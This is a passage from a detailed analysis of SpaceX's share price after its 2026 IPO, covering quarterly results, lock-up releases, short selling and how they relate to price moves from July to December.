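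The upper stage also restarted an engine in space and ran it for about 14 seconds. A ship needs to do this to leave orbit in a controlled way, so the test was important for the orbital flights that SpaceX planned next. About 65 minutes after liftoff, the ship came down in the Indian Ocean, tipped over and floated. Earlier ships had exploded at or before that point, so this was the first time SpaceX could look at an intact heat shield after re-entry.

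The booster did less well. It turned around and started its return burn, which the May booster had failed to do properly, but the burn ended early. Too few engines then restarted for the landing, and the booster hit the water hard. Payload counted five of the planned 13 engines, while SpacePolicyOnline counted eight from the webcast display. SpaceX hadn't planned to recover this booster, but it needs to land boosters reliably to make Starship cheap to fly. Musk said that on the next flight the company would try to catch one at the launch tower unless the data showed a problem.

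The title of Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) seems a fair description of the flight. SpaceX had now shown nearly everything it needed to attempt an orbital flight. In June its president, Gwynne Shotwell, had told CNBC that Flight 14 might be that attempt if Flight 13 went well.

On Monday 27 July, the first session after the flight, the shares fell 1.4% to $113.50. This counts somewhat against the theory that the aborted launch caused the big fall on 17 July. If investors had sold then because they doubted that Starship would work, the shares should have regained at least some of the loss after a mostly successful flight. Investors might have expected a success and bought beforehand, which would fit Thursday's rise, but the shares still fell 1.5% between Wednesday's close, before that rise, and Monday's. The booster's rough landing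 could have disappointed some people, and other large technology stocks were also having a bad month. One flight can't settle the matter, but the simplest reading is that Starship news had a modest effect on a share price that was falling for other reasons.

### The end of July

Monday was the 13th losing session out of 16, Quartz noted. Option traders spent $442 million on SpaceX contracts that day, mostly on puts, which can be used to bet on further falls. But four of the five largest trades were neutral or favorable to the stock. Every put also has a seller, who is paid to take the risk that the shares will drop, so heavy spending on puts is weaker evidence of general pessimism than it may seem.

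On Tuesday 28 July the shares fell to about $107 during the session, then rose almost 9% from that low to close at $116.41. That was 2.6% above Monday's close, so closing prices alone don't show the fall earlier in the day.

(The $107 may not have been the month's lowest price. Fund Library's page for 5 August has a low of $104.83 since the listing, without a date, and the shares did not go that low on 5 August itself. Raghunath has almost the same number, $104.88, as the low of the losing streak that ended on 20 July. But the lowest close in that streak was $119.85, and a $15 plunge and recovery would have been the main SpaceX story of the day. The date of the low is unclear, and the figure could be a data error.)

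The rebound lasted one session. The shares lost 3.3% on Wednesday, 0.3% on Thursday and 3.4% on Friday 31 July, when they closed at $108.37, their lowest close up to then. They fell 37% in July. An investment of $10,000 at the IPO price was now worth $8,027, and the same amount invested at the June peak was worth $4,803. SpaceX was due to report its first results as a listed company the following Tuesday.

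## How have the shares performed since August?

SpaceX's shares closed at their lowest price, $108.27, on Wednesday 5 August. They then rose by half in about two months, lost nearly three-quarters of that gain by 5 November, and closed at $132.01 on Friday 4 December. That is 2.2% below the $135 offer price and 27 cents below the low of 15 July, the day the shares first traded under $135.

| Date | Close | Against $135 | Event |
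|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 31 July | $108.37 | –19.7% | |
| Tue 4 August | $125.33 | –7.2% | Second-quarter results, after the close |
| Wed 5 August | $108.27 | –19.8% | Lowest close since the listing |
| Mon 10 August | about $138.80 | +2.8% | First close back above $135 |
| Wed 12 August | $146.15 | +8.3% | |
| Tue 22 September | $154.72 | +14.6% | |
| Mon 12 October | $163.41 | +21.0% | Probable high point of the recovery |
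| Tue 20 October | $147.79 | +9.5% | Third-quarter results, after the close |
| Wed 21 October | $159.31 | +18.0% | |
| Thu 22 October | about $145 | +7% | Lock-up release |
| Fri 30 October | $134.70 | –0.2% | Below $135 again |
| Thu 5 November | $123.62 | –8.4% | |
| Fri 6 November | $134.27 | –0.5% | |
| Thu 3 December | $138.74 | +2.8% | |
| Fri 4 December | $132.01 | –2.2% | |

### Good results and a 14% fall

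SpaceX published its first results as a listed company on the evening of 4 August. Revenue for April to June was $7.81 billion, 92% more than a year earlier, and the net loss roughly halved to $541 million. Analysts had expected revenue of $6.93 billion and a loss of 26 cents a share, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). The loss was 9 cents a share.

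Renting out computing power was the new source of growth. Contracts that SpaceX signed during the quarter brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue. Without them, the segment would have grown by about 30% over the year instead of 247%. The company as a whole would still have grown by about half, mainly because Starlink had doubled its subscribers to 12 million. The average subscriber paid $66 a month, down from $85.

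The shares had gained more than 9% that day and closed at $125.33, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). They then fell about 8% in after-hours trading. On Wednesday they opened near $110 and closed at $108.27, down almost 14%. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, reached a record the same day (Evans, *SpaceX left behind as US stocks rally*, 2026).

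About nine-tenths of the August loss had occurred by the time the market opened, compared with less than a third of the 16.4% loss on 22 June. The August fall therefore looks much more like a response to news. Gerut (2026) reports in *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots* that Melissa Otto of S&P Global attributed it to capital spending on AI, which was more than double what analysts had expected. The shares kept falling as Musk spoke on the conference call, even though he said SpaceX was aiming for $1 trillion of annual revenue in 2030, a year earlier than its previous target.

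Still, part of Wednesday's 14% loss reversed the rise before the results. The shares had closed at about $114.50 on Monday, so they fell between 5% and 6% over Tuesday and Wednesday together.

(Monday 3 August was also the day of the lowest trade since the listing, $104.83, according to The Motley Fool's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Just Closed Above Its $135 IPO Price*.)

### Back above $135 in three sessions

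The shares rose 6.1% to $114.92 on Thursday 6 August, according to KIRO 7's *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026). They gained another 16% on Friday, to just short of the offer price. On Monday 10 August they closed above it for the first time since 15 July, after 17 straight closes below it. Dow Jones' *Two Reasons Space X Stock is Falling After Regaining Offer Price* reported them down 1.2% at $137.14 before the market opened on Tuesday, which puts Monday's close at about $138.80.

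Other accounts date the return above $135 to 12 August, probably because the shares slipped back under that price on the 11th, as PULSE's *SpaceX Stock Falls Back Below IPO Price, Snaps Three-Day Streak* (2026) noted. Dow Jones connected the dip to disappointing results from AST SpaceMobile, another satellite communications company. SpaceX closed at $146.15 on the 12th, according to Webull's *SpaceX Stock Climbs Back Above Its $135 IPO Price*.

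The shares rose 35% over five sessions in August. That week made up more than two-thirds of the recovery, so any account of the recovery has to explain it.

The Motley Fool attributed the 16% rise to the second-quarter results, especially the growth in AI revenue. But investors had those figures on the evening of 4 August and responded by selling. They may have needed a few days to decide that the spending would pay off. Argus Research, for example, upgraded the stock from "hold" to "buy" on 7 August, citing "rapid payback" on SpaceX's AI infrastructure. One upgrade seems a weak explanation for such a large rise, though, because nearly 80% of the analysts covering the company already recommended buying it.

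Another theory concerns short sellers, who sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. When the price rises they lose money, and some buy shares to limit the loss, which pushes the price up further. Matt Maley of the brokerage Miller Tabak told Bloomberg he was sure some had done so that Friday, in a story The Star ran as *SpaceX nears IPO price again after staging US$327bil rally* (2026). The article's data seem at first to support him, since short sellers' positions fell from more than 36% of the float on Wednesday to about 16% on Friday.

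However, Thursday's lock-up release had increased the float from 639 million shares to 1.55 billion. Short sellers owed about 230 million shares at 36% of the old float and about 250 million at 16% of the new one, so by this count they had not reduced their bets. The drop from 36% to 16% is not evidence that they bought shares back, though some may have done so on Friday without the estimates reflecting it yet.

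Many short sellers did close their positions later. Equibles put the number of shares sold short at 162 million in early October. If the two counts are comparable, short sellers had bought back about 90 million shares over two months, roughly one average day's trading volume. Those purchases could have supported the price a little but could hardly have driven it.

The remaining explanation is relief that the lock-up release had passed without a wave of selling. Traders who had avoided or sold the stock because of the release could now buy it. This explanation fits the timing better than the others do, because the shares began rising on the day of the release.

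### A slow climb to October

The shares rose slowly over the next seven weeks. They ended August at $143.69 and September at $150.86, according to Digrin's monthly price history. On 3 September they reached $149.80. Trading Economics' *SpaceX Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026) listed this as a seven-week high.

The shares closed at $154.72 on 22 September, a small peak in this range, and were back at $148.07 seven sessions later, on 1 October. A 4% drop over more than a week is minor for SpaceX and probably doesn't need its own explanation.

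The next day, Friday 2 October, does stand out, because the shares rose 7.35% to $158.96 and added about $144 billion to SpaceX's market value. The general market can't have caused the rise, since a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was up only 0.9% for the month so far. Early that month SpaceX agreed to buy radio spectrum from the investment firm Grain Management to improve its Starlink phone service indoors. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $8 billion. Even if the spectrum was worth twice that, SpaceX would have gained only $8 billion from the deal, a small fraction of that day's increase in market value.

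Expectations for the coming results more likely explain why the shares were strong in early October. In August Musk forecast that SpaceX's annualized revenue, including Cursor, would reach $100 billion by December. That is equivalent to about $8.3 billion in a single month, more than SpaceX took in during the whole second quarter. SpaceX had also signed cloud computing deals worth $6.7 billion for the second half of the year, so investors had some reason to expect a large jump in revenue.

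The shares closed at $163.41 on 12 October, going by the Google Finance quote for the following day. They then fell almost 10% in the six sessions before the results.

### The first profitable quarter

SpaceX published its third-quarter results on Tuesday 20 October. Some later reports can be read as giving the date as 22 October, the day the company filed its longer quarterly report with the SEC. Revenue was $14.6 billion, up 161% from a year earlier and 87% from the previous quarter. The third-quarter forecasts, except the one for earnings per share, come from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

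| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Forecast for third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.81 billion | $14.58 billion | $12.86 billion |
| of which AI | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion | $6.47 billion |
| of which Connectivity | $4.29 billion | $5.25 billion | $4.92 billion |
| of which Space | $0.96 billion | $1.77 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | –$0.14 billion | +$2.79 billion | +$2.33 billion |
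| Net profit or loss | –$0.54 billion | +$4.4 billion | |
| Earnings per share | –$0.09 | +$0.35 | +$0.13 |

The AI segment, which SpaceX had renamed "Super Intelligence", produced about three-quarters of the increase in revenue since the second quarter and now brought in more than Starlink. If Anthropic paid the full $1.25 billion a month throughout the third quarter, it accounted for half of the segment's revenue. That quarter was also the first to include Cursor, though only from mid-August.

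The one clear disappointment was that Starlink added 1.6 million consumer subscribers, when analysts had expected 2.29 million. Starlink's revenue still beat the forecast. Equibles lists average monthly revenue per consumer subscriber at $69 at the end of September, up $3 from the second quarter.

SpaceX's net profit of $4.4 billion overstates how much the business earned. It was $1.6 billion higher than the operating profit, whereas net profit is usually lower because companies pay interest and tax. According to the reconciliation on Equibles, SpaceX had about $1.0 billion of other income and a tax benefit of $390 million, and earned about $200 million more in interest on its cash than it paid on its debts. The operating profit of $2.8 billion is a better guide to the business, and it was up from a loss of $143 million three months earlier.

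(Gerut's article gives the net loss of a year earlier as $5.5 billion. That is the size of the change between the two years. The loss was about $1.1 billion.)

Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen said SpaceX expected revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027. The middle of that range is 2.4 times third-quarter revenue and almost twice the company's revenue for all of 2025. SpaceX also repeated its forecast that annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026. Its August earnings release had included no forecast, although Musk gave several on the call.

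Signed contracts made the forecast somewhat more credible. SpaceX's backlog, the value of work it has contracted for but not yet delivered, grew from $47.5 billion at the end of June to $63 billion at the end of September. But that backlog is less than two quarters of revenue at the rate SpaceX expected for early 2027, so much of the forecast depended on signing new contracts or keeping customers who are free to leave.

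The shares rose 6.6% after hours, according to Investing.com's summary of the call in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*, and closed on Wednesday at $159.31, up 7.8%. In August, they had fallen 14% after better-than-expected results. The new forecast may explain much of the difference, because in October investors could see both the spending and the revenue SpaceX expected from it. Even so, the shares closed about $4 lower than on 12 October. Some investors may have sold before the results in case they were bad, then bought again.

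### Below $135 again

The gain lasted one day. *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) reports that the shares fell about 9% on Thursday 22 October, cutting SpaceX's market value by roughly $195 billion. About 197 million shares traded, twice the usual number. Carter linked the fall to a lock-up release that day.

Another possible reason is that SpaceX's quarterly report, filed the same day, disclosed that a committee was evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's electric car company. A merger could dilute SpaceX's shareholders or tie them to a business they had chosen not to own. The release is the more obvious cause, and investors may already have known about the merger idea, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the whole 9% to either event.

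The shares were at about $145 on 28 October. They fell below the $135 offer price on the 29th or 30th, for the first time since August, and ended the month at $134.70. By 5 November they were down to $123.62, but the next day they rose 8.6% to $134.27.

On 26 October, SpaceX disclosed a deal in which a company managed by the investment firm Apollo would buy AI chips and lease them to SpaceX for about $40 billion. The lease could have revived worries about spending, but the shares barely moved in the first two days after its disclosure. On 6 November, the day of the 8.6% rise, SpaceX announced that a director, Donald Harrison, had resigned, without any disagreement over how the company was run. His resignation seems unlikely to have caused the rise.

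Markets were also becoming more nervous. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing, rose from 15 on 2 October to 28 on 6 November. The S&P 500 fund lost 5.6% in the four weeks to 6 November, while SpaceX lost 17.4%. The timing of the two declines does not match very well, though:

| Period | SpaceX | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September to 2 October | +6.2% | –0.5% |
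| 9 to 30 October | –17% | –3% |
| 30 October to 6 November | –0.3% | –2.7% |

If SpaceX tends to move three times as much as the market, the market accounts for about half of its October fall. The following week, the market fell almost as much again, but SpaceX ended the week about where it had started. Something more specific to the company must also have contributed in October, and the best candidate is whatever caused the 9% drop on the 22nd.

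The price moved back and forth across $135 for the rest of November. Before trading began on Friday 27 November, it was $127.44, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The US market had been closed on Thursday for Thanksgiving, but SpaceX had jumped on venues outside the regular exchanges, which *Weltraum-Aktie* (2026) attributed to new remarks by Musk. The shares rose 6% when the US market reopened, according to EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026).

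SpaceX shares closed at $138.74 on Thursday 3 December and fell 4.85% the next day. Shares in other companies that depend on AI spending fell further that Friday. Nvidia and Broadcom, which make AI chips, each lost almost 8%, and the cloud computing company Oracle lost more than 9%. Investors traded only 72 million SpaceX shares, compared with a recent average of 100 million, so there was no sign of a rush to sell this stock in particular.

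A move of that size is normal for SpaceX. Equibles calculated the stock's annualized volatility at 83% in November, which is equivalent to a typical daily move of about 5% (83% divided by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year). On 4 December the shares were $2.99 below the offer price, less than half a typical daily move, so whether they closed above or below $135 that week depended largely on the day.

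### Compared with the S&P 500

At the 2 October close, an investor who had paid $135 in the IPO was up 17.7%, while Equibles' figures imply that the S&P 500 fund had gained about 4% since mid-May. By 6 November both investments had lost 0.5%. The comparison is approximate because the fund's period starts almost four weeks before SpaceX listed, and the market may have moved by a few percent in that time.

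SpaceX shares were also much riskier than the S&P 500, even though the returns were equal. They lost more than half their value between their peak of $225.64 in June and their low of $104.83 in August. Their volatility of 83% was about three times what the VIX implied for the S&P 500 in early November, when the market was unusually nervous, and more than five times what it had implied a month earlier. An IPO buyer who had to sell in early August would have lost almost 20%, just as the S&P 500 reached a record.

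Most people who bought on the exchange in the first days did much worse than the index. Anyone who bought at the $150 opening trade had lost 10.5% by 6 November, and anyone who bought at the first day's close of $160.95 had lost 16.6%. By the 4 December close, those losses had grown to 12% and 18%, almost exactly the same as at the 15 July low.

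## Did the shares fall because so few had been on sale and many more were coming?

One explanation of the July fall is based on supply and demand for the shares and has little to do with SpaceX's business. In June, many people wanted a small number of shares and bid the price up. By July some of them had lost interest, and employees and early investors would soon be free to sell far more shares than the IPO had put on the market.

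That explanation fits July fairly well. It fits the next two months less well, because the price rose by half while the number of tradable shares more than quadrupled. Investors' fear of the coming shares seems to have hurt the price more than the shares' arrival did, at least until late October.

### What analysts said in July

In ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026), Dominic Pappalardo of Morningstar Wealth said that publicity had brought in a burst of buyers for the roughly 5% of the company on sale, and that their enthusiasm faded as SpaceX dropped out of the headlines.

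Trading volume supports the claim that interest faded. Average daily volume fell from 315 million shares in the first five sessions to 92 million in the five sessions to 2 July, according to Investing.com's *SpaceX (SPCX) Historical Data*. But the shares were still at $162 on 2 July, 20% above the offer price, so interest had cooled well before they fell to $135. Starship then put SpaceX back in the headlines in mid-July, and the price kept falling. The shares also fell after the Starship flight on 24 July, which counts against Steve Sosnick's similar complaint about a lack of reminders.

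Daniela Hathorn of the trading platform Capital.com told Reuters that the fall combined profit-taking, a rethink of the valuation and the unwinding of "extremely bullish positioning". Profit-taking is a plausible explanation for selling in June, when people who had paid $135 were up 49% at the record close, but by 15 July that gain had almost disappeared. Most holders who still had large profits had owned their shares since before the IPO, and the lock-up kept them from selling.

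Brokers' rules may have delayed some sales until July. Fidelity penalized customers who sold their IPO shares within 15 days, and Robinhood and SoFi penalized sales within 30 days. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX Update*, a report for the research firm PitchBook, expected a modest increase in selling as these periods ended. The 30 days ran out over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, just after the long losing streak began on Friday the 10th. But individual investors received only about 128 million shares in the IPO, and if they had sold half of them that week, the sales would have amounted to less than one ordinary day's trading.

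Justus Parmar, whose firm Fortuna Investments owns SpaceX shares, thought that many holders wanted to turn some of their stock into cash. But the lock-up barred insiders from selling until August, with small exceptions such as sales to pay tax on stock awards. It also barred them from hedging with options or short sales. Parmar added that investors would see more holders cashing out during the year.

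There is better evidence that some buyers were holding back. Jay Hatfield of Infrastructure Capital Advisors told Randewich on 16 July that the stock looked relatively safe for a trade, but that his firm would not hold a large position "because they do have the lockup coming". The investment bank Piper Sandler gave the stock a neutral rating the same day, citing its valuation and the coming lock-up releases, according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Continues Slide Below IPO Price After Last-Second Starship Abort* (2026). Buyers who wait can lower the price even before the locked-up shares can be sold.

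### How much of SpaceX was on sale?

Published figures for the float include about 4%, just under 5% and 7.4%. They differ because some are percentages of all SpaceX's shares and others of Class A shares only, and because some leave out the shares the underwriters bought through the over-allotment option. In its preliminary prospectus, SpaceX expected to have 7.38 billion Class A and 5.70 billion Class B shares after the sale, before any over-allotment.

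| Shares sold | Share of the whole company | Share of Class A only |
|---|---|---|
| 555.6 million, without the over-allotment | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 638.9 million, with the over-allotment | 4.9% | 8.6% |

The 7.4% figure seems to mix the two rows. Dividing 555.6 million by 7.46 billion, the number of Class A shares after the over-allotment, gives 7.4%.

The best single figure for the portion of SpaceX on sale is 4.9%. It includes the extra shares, which the banks took at once, and is a percentage of Class A and Class B shares combined, because Class B shares represent ownership of the same company and can convert into Class A. Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* put the first lock-up release at 12% of the total, but it was 12% of Class A shares and 7% of the whole company.

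The number of shares available matters more than their percentage of the total, and 639 million was small compared with demand. About 2.5 billion shares traded in the first 14 sessions, almost four times the float.

### Why scarcity can raise a price

Suppose investors as a group would hold 600 million shares at $200, 1.5 billion at $150 and 5 billion at $110. If only 600 million are available, the most enthusiastic investors can own all of them, and the price is $200. People who think SpaceX is worth $110 don't buy, so their opinion has little effect on the price. If the supply grows to 1.5 billion, the price has to fall to $150 to attract enough holders, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company.

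Axios' *SpaceX falls under IPO price, as lockup expirations loom* (2026) suggested that later releases of shares would give a more accurate picture of the company's "true value".

But the example leaves out that a share released from a lock-up already has an owner. If that owner would rather keep it than sell at $200, the release adds as much demand as supply and the price needn't move. The effect on the price depends on how many of the newly freed holders want to sell at the current price.

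There were good reasons to expect many of these holders to sell. An employee whose wealth is nearly all in SpaceX has reason to sell some shares even if they think the stock will rise, and most employees had received their shares at far lower prices. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that a lot of holders needed to sell because they had pledged stock to buy homes, cars and even private islands. Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock sales* expressed a common view.

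Index funds would also buy more shares as the float grew, because many indexes give a company more weight when more of its shares can trade. But Granda estimated that these funds would absorb less than 9% of the supply in the first year.

### When the locked-up shares could be sold

Many companies release all their locked-up shares 180 days after the IPO. SpaceX spread out its releases to avoid one large wave of selling. Ali Perry, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said in BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX to allow early share resale before usual six‑month lock-up* that this "doesn't eliminate the impact, just redistributes it". Airbnb, DoorDash and Snowflake had used similar arrangements in 2020 and 2021. Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital called SpaceX's series of releases the longest his firm had seen, according to MoneyWeek's *SpaceX share price crashes back to earth following results*.

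About 4.7 billion shares were under the standard 180-day lock-up. The next table combines the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus with the dates in The Motley Fool's *Here's What Retail Investors Need to Know About SpaceX's Lockup Cliff* (2026) and the actual dates of the quarterly results.

| Date | Trigger | Shares freed | Tradable shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | IPO | 639 million | 0.64 billion |
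| 6 August | Second-quarter results (20%) | 911.5 million | 1.55 billion |
| 20 August | Day 70 (7%) | 319.0 million | 1.87 billion |
| 9 September | Day 90 (7%) | 319.0 million | 2.19 billion |
| 10 September | Day 91, affiliates | about 46 million | 2.23 billion |
| 24 September | Day 105 (7%) | 328.4 million | 2.56 billion |
| 9 October | Day 120 (7%) | 328.4 million | 2.89 billion |
| 22 October | Third-quarter results (28%) | about 1.31 billion | 4.20 billion |
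| 24 October | Day 135 (7%) | 328.4 million | 4.53 billion |
| 8 December | Day 180 (the rest) | 797.6 million | 5.33 billion |

The releases tied to results came on the second full trading day after SpaceX published them. Affiliates are directors, executives and others with influence over the company, who had to wait until day 91 to sell and face limits on how much they can sell at a time. After that day the 7% blocks include their shares, which is why those blocks are slightly larger. (The prospectus allows up to 59.1 million affiliates' shares on 10 September, but that maximum assumes an extra release in August that did not happen.)

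All the counts are upper limits on what holders could sell. They also leave out shares SpaceX has issued since the IPO, such as those it used to buy Cursor.

By 8 December, about 40% of the company will be free to trade. Large holders agreed to keep another 1.76 billion shares locked up for longer. Those shares will be released in six stages between the fourth-quarter results in early 2027 and the second-quarter results that summer. Musk can't sell any of his shares until mid-June 2027, when up to 6.4 billion, including some he would get from options, all become sellable at once. He has said he won't sell them.

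### How the fall postponed some of the supply

The lock-up terms would have allowed another 455.8 million shares to be sold from 6 August if the stock had closed at $175.50 or higher, 30% above the offer price, on at least five of the ten trading days ending with the results.

SpaceX's highest close in those ten days was $125.33, far below $175.50. The shares had closed above that level only four times, all in their first five sessions.

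The July fall reduced the supply that investors had to worry about in the short run. It cut the August release by a third, from a possible 1.37 billion shares to 911.5 million. The lock-up moved the difference to 8 December, raising that day's release from 328.4 million shares to 797.6 million.

Some of the coverage in July made the August release sound larger than it was likely to be. On 17 July Axios gave the upper limit of 1.37 billion shares, although the price would have had to rise by a third within days for that many to be released. Axios also calculated that the release could roughly quadruple the supply of tradable shares. The upper limit would only have tripled the supply, and the actual release multiplied it by 2.4.

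### Why would a date everyone knows matter?

If everyone expected the price to drop from $135 to $120 on 6 August, holders would try to sell on 5 August. Others would expect that and sell on the 4th, and so on, so the price would drop to $120 straight away. By this logic, a release of shares affects the price when investors learn about it. SpaceX published the percentages in May and the share counts on 3 June, so people who bought in the IPO should already have paid less because of the coming releases.

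But many of the people setting the price in June were probably not thinking about August. Nobody knew how many holders would sell, and estimates could change from week to week. Traders who did expect a fall could profit from it only by selling borrowed shares, which was risky in a stock that had just risen by half in three days. For reasons like these, the price of a new stock often falls as a release of shares approaches, as Quartz noted when SpaceX published its plans.

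Research on earlier IPOs shows that some of the effect on the share price can still come when the lock-up expires. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), by Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, examined 1,948 lock-up agreements from US IPOs between 1988 and 1997. In the three days around the expiry, the shares did 1.5% worse than expected on average. Trading volume rose by about 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger at companies with venture capital backing, because venture funds sold more aggressively than executives and other holders.

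Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson found much the same in *The IPO Lock-Up Period* (2000), a study of IPOs from the late 1990s. Prices fell by 1% to 3% when the lock-up ended, and trading volume rose by about 40%. They took this as evidence that a larger supply of shares lowers the price even without news. Trading costs were too high for investors to profit from the pattern, which helps explain why it persisted.

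These effects are tiny next to SpaceX's 37% fall in July. A 1.5% drop would be hard to detect in a stock that moved an average of 3.5% a day that month. SpaceX's share releases were unusually large compared with its float, so a larger effect is plausible, but the studies can't show how much larger.

Jay Ritter, the finance professor, made the same point about the float before the first release. He told Axios that lock-up expiries do put downward pressure on prices, but that not all the freed shares would reach the market. He thought "a little bit of a further dip" was quite possible. The July price suggests investors were expecting a much larger drop.

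### The short sellers came first

Ritter also expected short sellers to support the price during the release, because they would eventually have to buy shares to return to the lenders. Short positions grew from 23.3 million shares in mid-June to 219.3 million by 29 July, the latter equal to 34% of the float and worth $24.6 billion, according to Investing.com's *Short sellers pile into SpaceX ahead of earnings, lockup expiration* (2026). That was more in dollars than the short position in Tesla.

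Short selling adds to supply much as a lock-up release does. When a short seller borrows a share and sells it, the buyer owns it while the lender still expects to get it back, so investors have to be willing to hold two positions instead of one. By late July, investors held positions equal to about 858 million shares in a stock with a float of 639 million. Short sellers caused the first large increase in supply, weeks before any insider could sell.

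Most of this short selling happened before the price fell below $135. EquiLend's *SpaceX Bears Breach Orbit* (2026) reports that the number of shares on loan rose from 18.6 million just after the listing to 211.6 million on 10 July. Shares on loan and shares sold short are slightly different measures, but together they suggest that short sellers added little to their positions after 10 July. The price fell from about $152 on 9 July to $112.55 on 29 July. Short sellers may well have contributed to the decline in June and early July, but they seem to have been less important in the weeks when the stock fell below its offer price.

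Their profits also support this. Short sellers had made almost $8 billion by late July, according to Capital Brief's *Short-sellers bank billions betting against SpaceX*. That is about $40 a share on roughly 200 million shares, which implies that they had sold at an average price of around $150.

Some commentators thought that a lack of short sellers had inflated the price in June, but pessimists seem to have been held back more by fear than by a shortage of shares to borrow. Just after the listing, traders had borrowed only 22% of the shares that lenders were offering, so anyone whose broker could reach those lenders could sell the stock short. *SPCX Stock Suffers First Post-IPO Drop* (Sri, 2026) nevertheless described the start of options trading as the first practical way to bet against the stock. Even in mid-July, borrowing a share cost just 1.5% of its value a year.

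Shares to borrow did become scarce later. S3 Partners, which tracks short selling, estimated that about 95% of the shares available to borrow were on loan before the August results, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says He Tries to 'Warn' Short Sellers* (2026).

The buying by short sellers that Ritter described offset only a small part of the new supply. If every short seller had bought back their shares on 6 August, they would have absorbed about a quarter of the shares released that day. By early October they had bought back only about 90 million shares, or 4% of the roughly 2.25 billion released from the lock-up by 9 October.

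### What happened at each release

If extra supply was the main cause of the fall, the price should have dropped at or soon after the releases, and dropped most after the largest ones. Closing prices are available for the days around the releases on 6 August and 22 October. For the other releases, the table uses the nearest closing prices available, some of which are more than a week away.

| Release | Increase in tradable shares | Price before | Price after | Change |
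|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 143% | $108.27 (5 August) | $114.92 (6 August) | +6% |
| 20 August | 21% | $146.15 (12 August) | $143.69 (31 August) | –2% |
| 9 and 10 September | 20% | $143.69 (31 August) | $154.72 (22 September) | +8% |
| 24 September | 15% | $154.72 (22 September) | $148.07 (1 October) | –4% |
| 9 October | 13% | $158.96 (2 October) | $163.41 (12 October) | +3% |
| 22 October | 45% | $159.31 (21 October) | about $145 (22 October) | –9% |
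| 24 October | 8% | about $145 (22 October) | about $145 (28 October) | about 0% |

The release on 6 August was by far the largest relative to the float, yet the shares rose. Some insiders sold, but there were enough buyers to meet the heavy selling. *How SpaceX's most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that about 7 million shares changed hands in a single deal at about $107 as trading opened. That was only about 1% below the previous close, so the seller didn't have to offer much of a discount. By midday investors had traded more than $23 billion of stock, according to Reuters' *SpaceX stock climbs as shares available for trading more than double* (2026). At the day's prices, that is about 210 million shares.

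The price showed no clear pattern around the four smaller releases that followed. It rose around two and fell around the other two, and every change was within the stock's normal range. The price rose 51% from the close on 5 August to the close on 12 October, a period that included six releases if the two in September are counted separately.

By early December, there were about seven times as many tradable shares as in June, and the price was 2% below the $135 IPO price. This is strong evidence against the idea that the price had been high only because shares were scarce. SpaceX's revenue had grown enormously in the meantime, so the price might have been higher if the extra shares had not become tradable. But if scarcity had accounted for most of the price, better results would have had to offset a very large fall in it.

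The shares fell by about $44 between 9 July and 5 August, the day before the first release, and recovered almost 90% of that loss in the next five sessions. This supports Gil Luria's view that the shares fell in anticipation of the release. It doesn't prove it, because investors were also reacting to the second-quarter results in those five sessions, and the release schedule hadn't changed on 9 July, when the slide began.

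### Why was October different?

The release on 22 October was smaller than the August one relative to the float, but larger in number of shares and dollar value. It freed about 1.31 billion shares, worth $209 billion at the previous day's close, compared with about $99 billion for the August release. Holders also had more reason to sell at $159 in October than at $108 in August.

Yet the trading that day doesn't suggest that insiders sold heavily. About 197 million shares changed hands, fewer than in the first half of the session on 6 August. If all the volume above the usual level came from holders newly allowed to sell, they sold about 100 million shares, less than 8% of what they could have sold. The biggest difference from August was the number of buyers. In August many people had been waiting for the release to pass before buying, but by October the shares had risen for two months and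 there may have been few such people left.

The contrast between the two days is also smaller than it looks. Both releases came two days after results, and both times the share price moved in the opposite direction from the day before. Over the full span of each episode, the price barely changed:

| Episode | Close before | Close on the release day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 August | about $114.50 | $114.92 | about 0% |
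| 20 to 22 October | $147.79 | about $145 | –2% |

The two weeks afterwards provide stronger evidence that supply mattered. Between 22 and 26 October, the lock-up freed about 1.64 billion shares, more than all the releases of the previous two months combined. (The 24 October release fell on a Saturday, so Monday the 26th was the first chance to sell those shares.) The price dropped another 15% by 5 November. Large holders often sell gradually to avoid pushing the price down, and steady selling by insiders would explain the drop, as would the nervous market and doubts about a merger with Tesla. Records of who sold would help separate these causes, but most employees and small early investors don't have to disclose their sales.

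Carter reports that the last release under the 180-day lock-up will come after the market closes on 8 December. Its 797.6 million shares were worth about $105 billion at the 4 December close, or about eight days of normal trading. Investors don't seem to have feared this release as much as the first. SpaceX shares ended November at $139.77, according to Digrin's price history, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*, and were only a dollar lower on 3 December. They fell the next day as part of a wider drop in AI stocks, so that fall is little evidence of how investors viewed the release.

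## Was $135 too high a price for the business?

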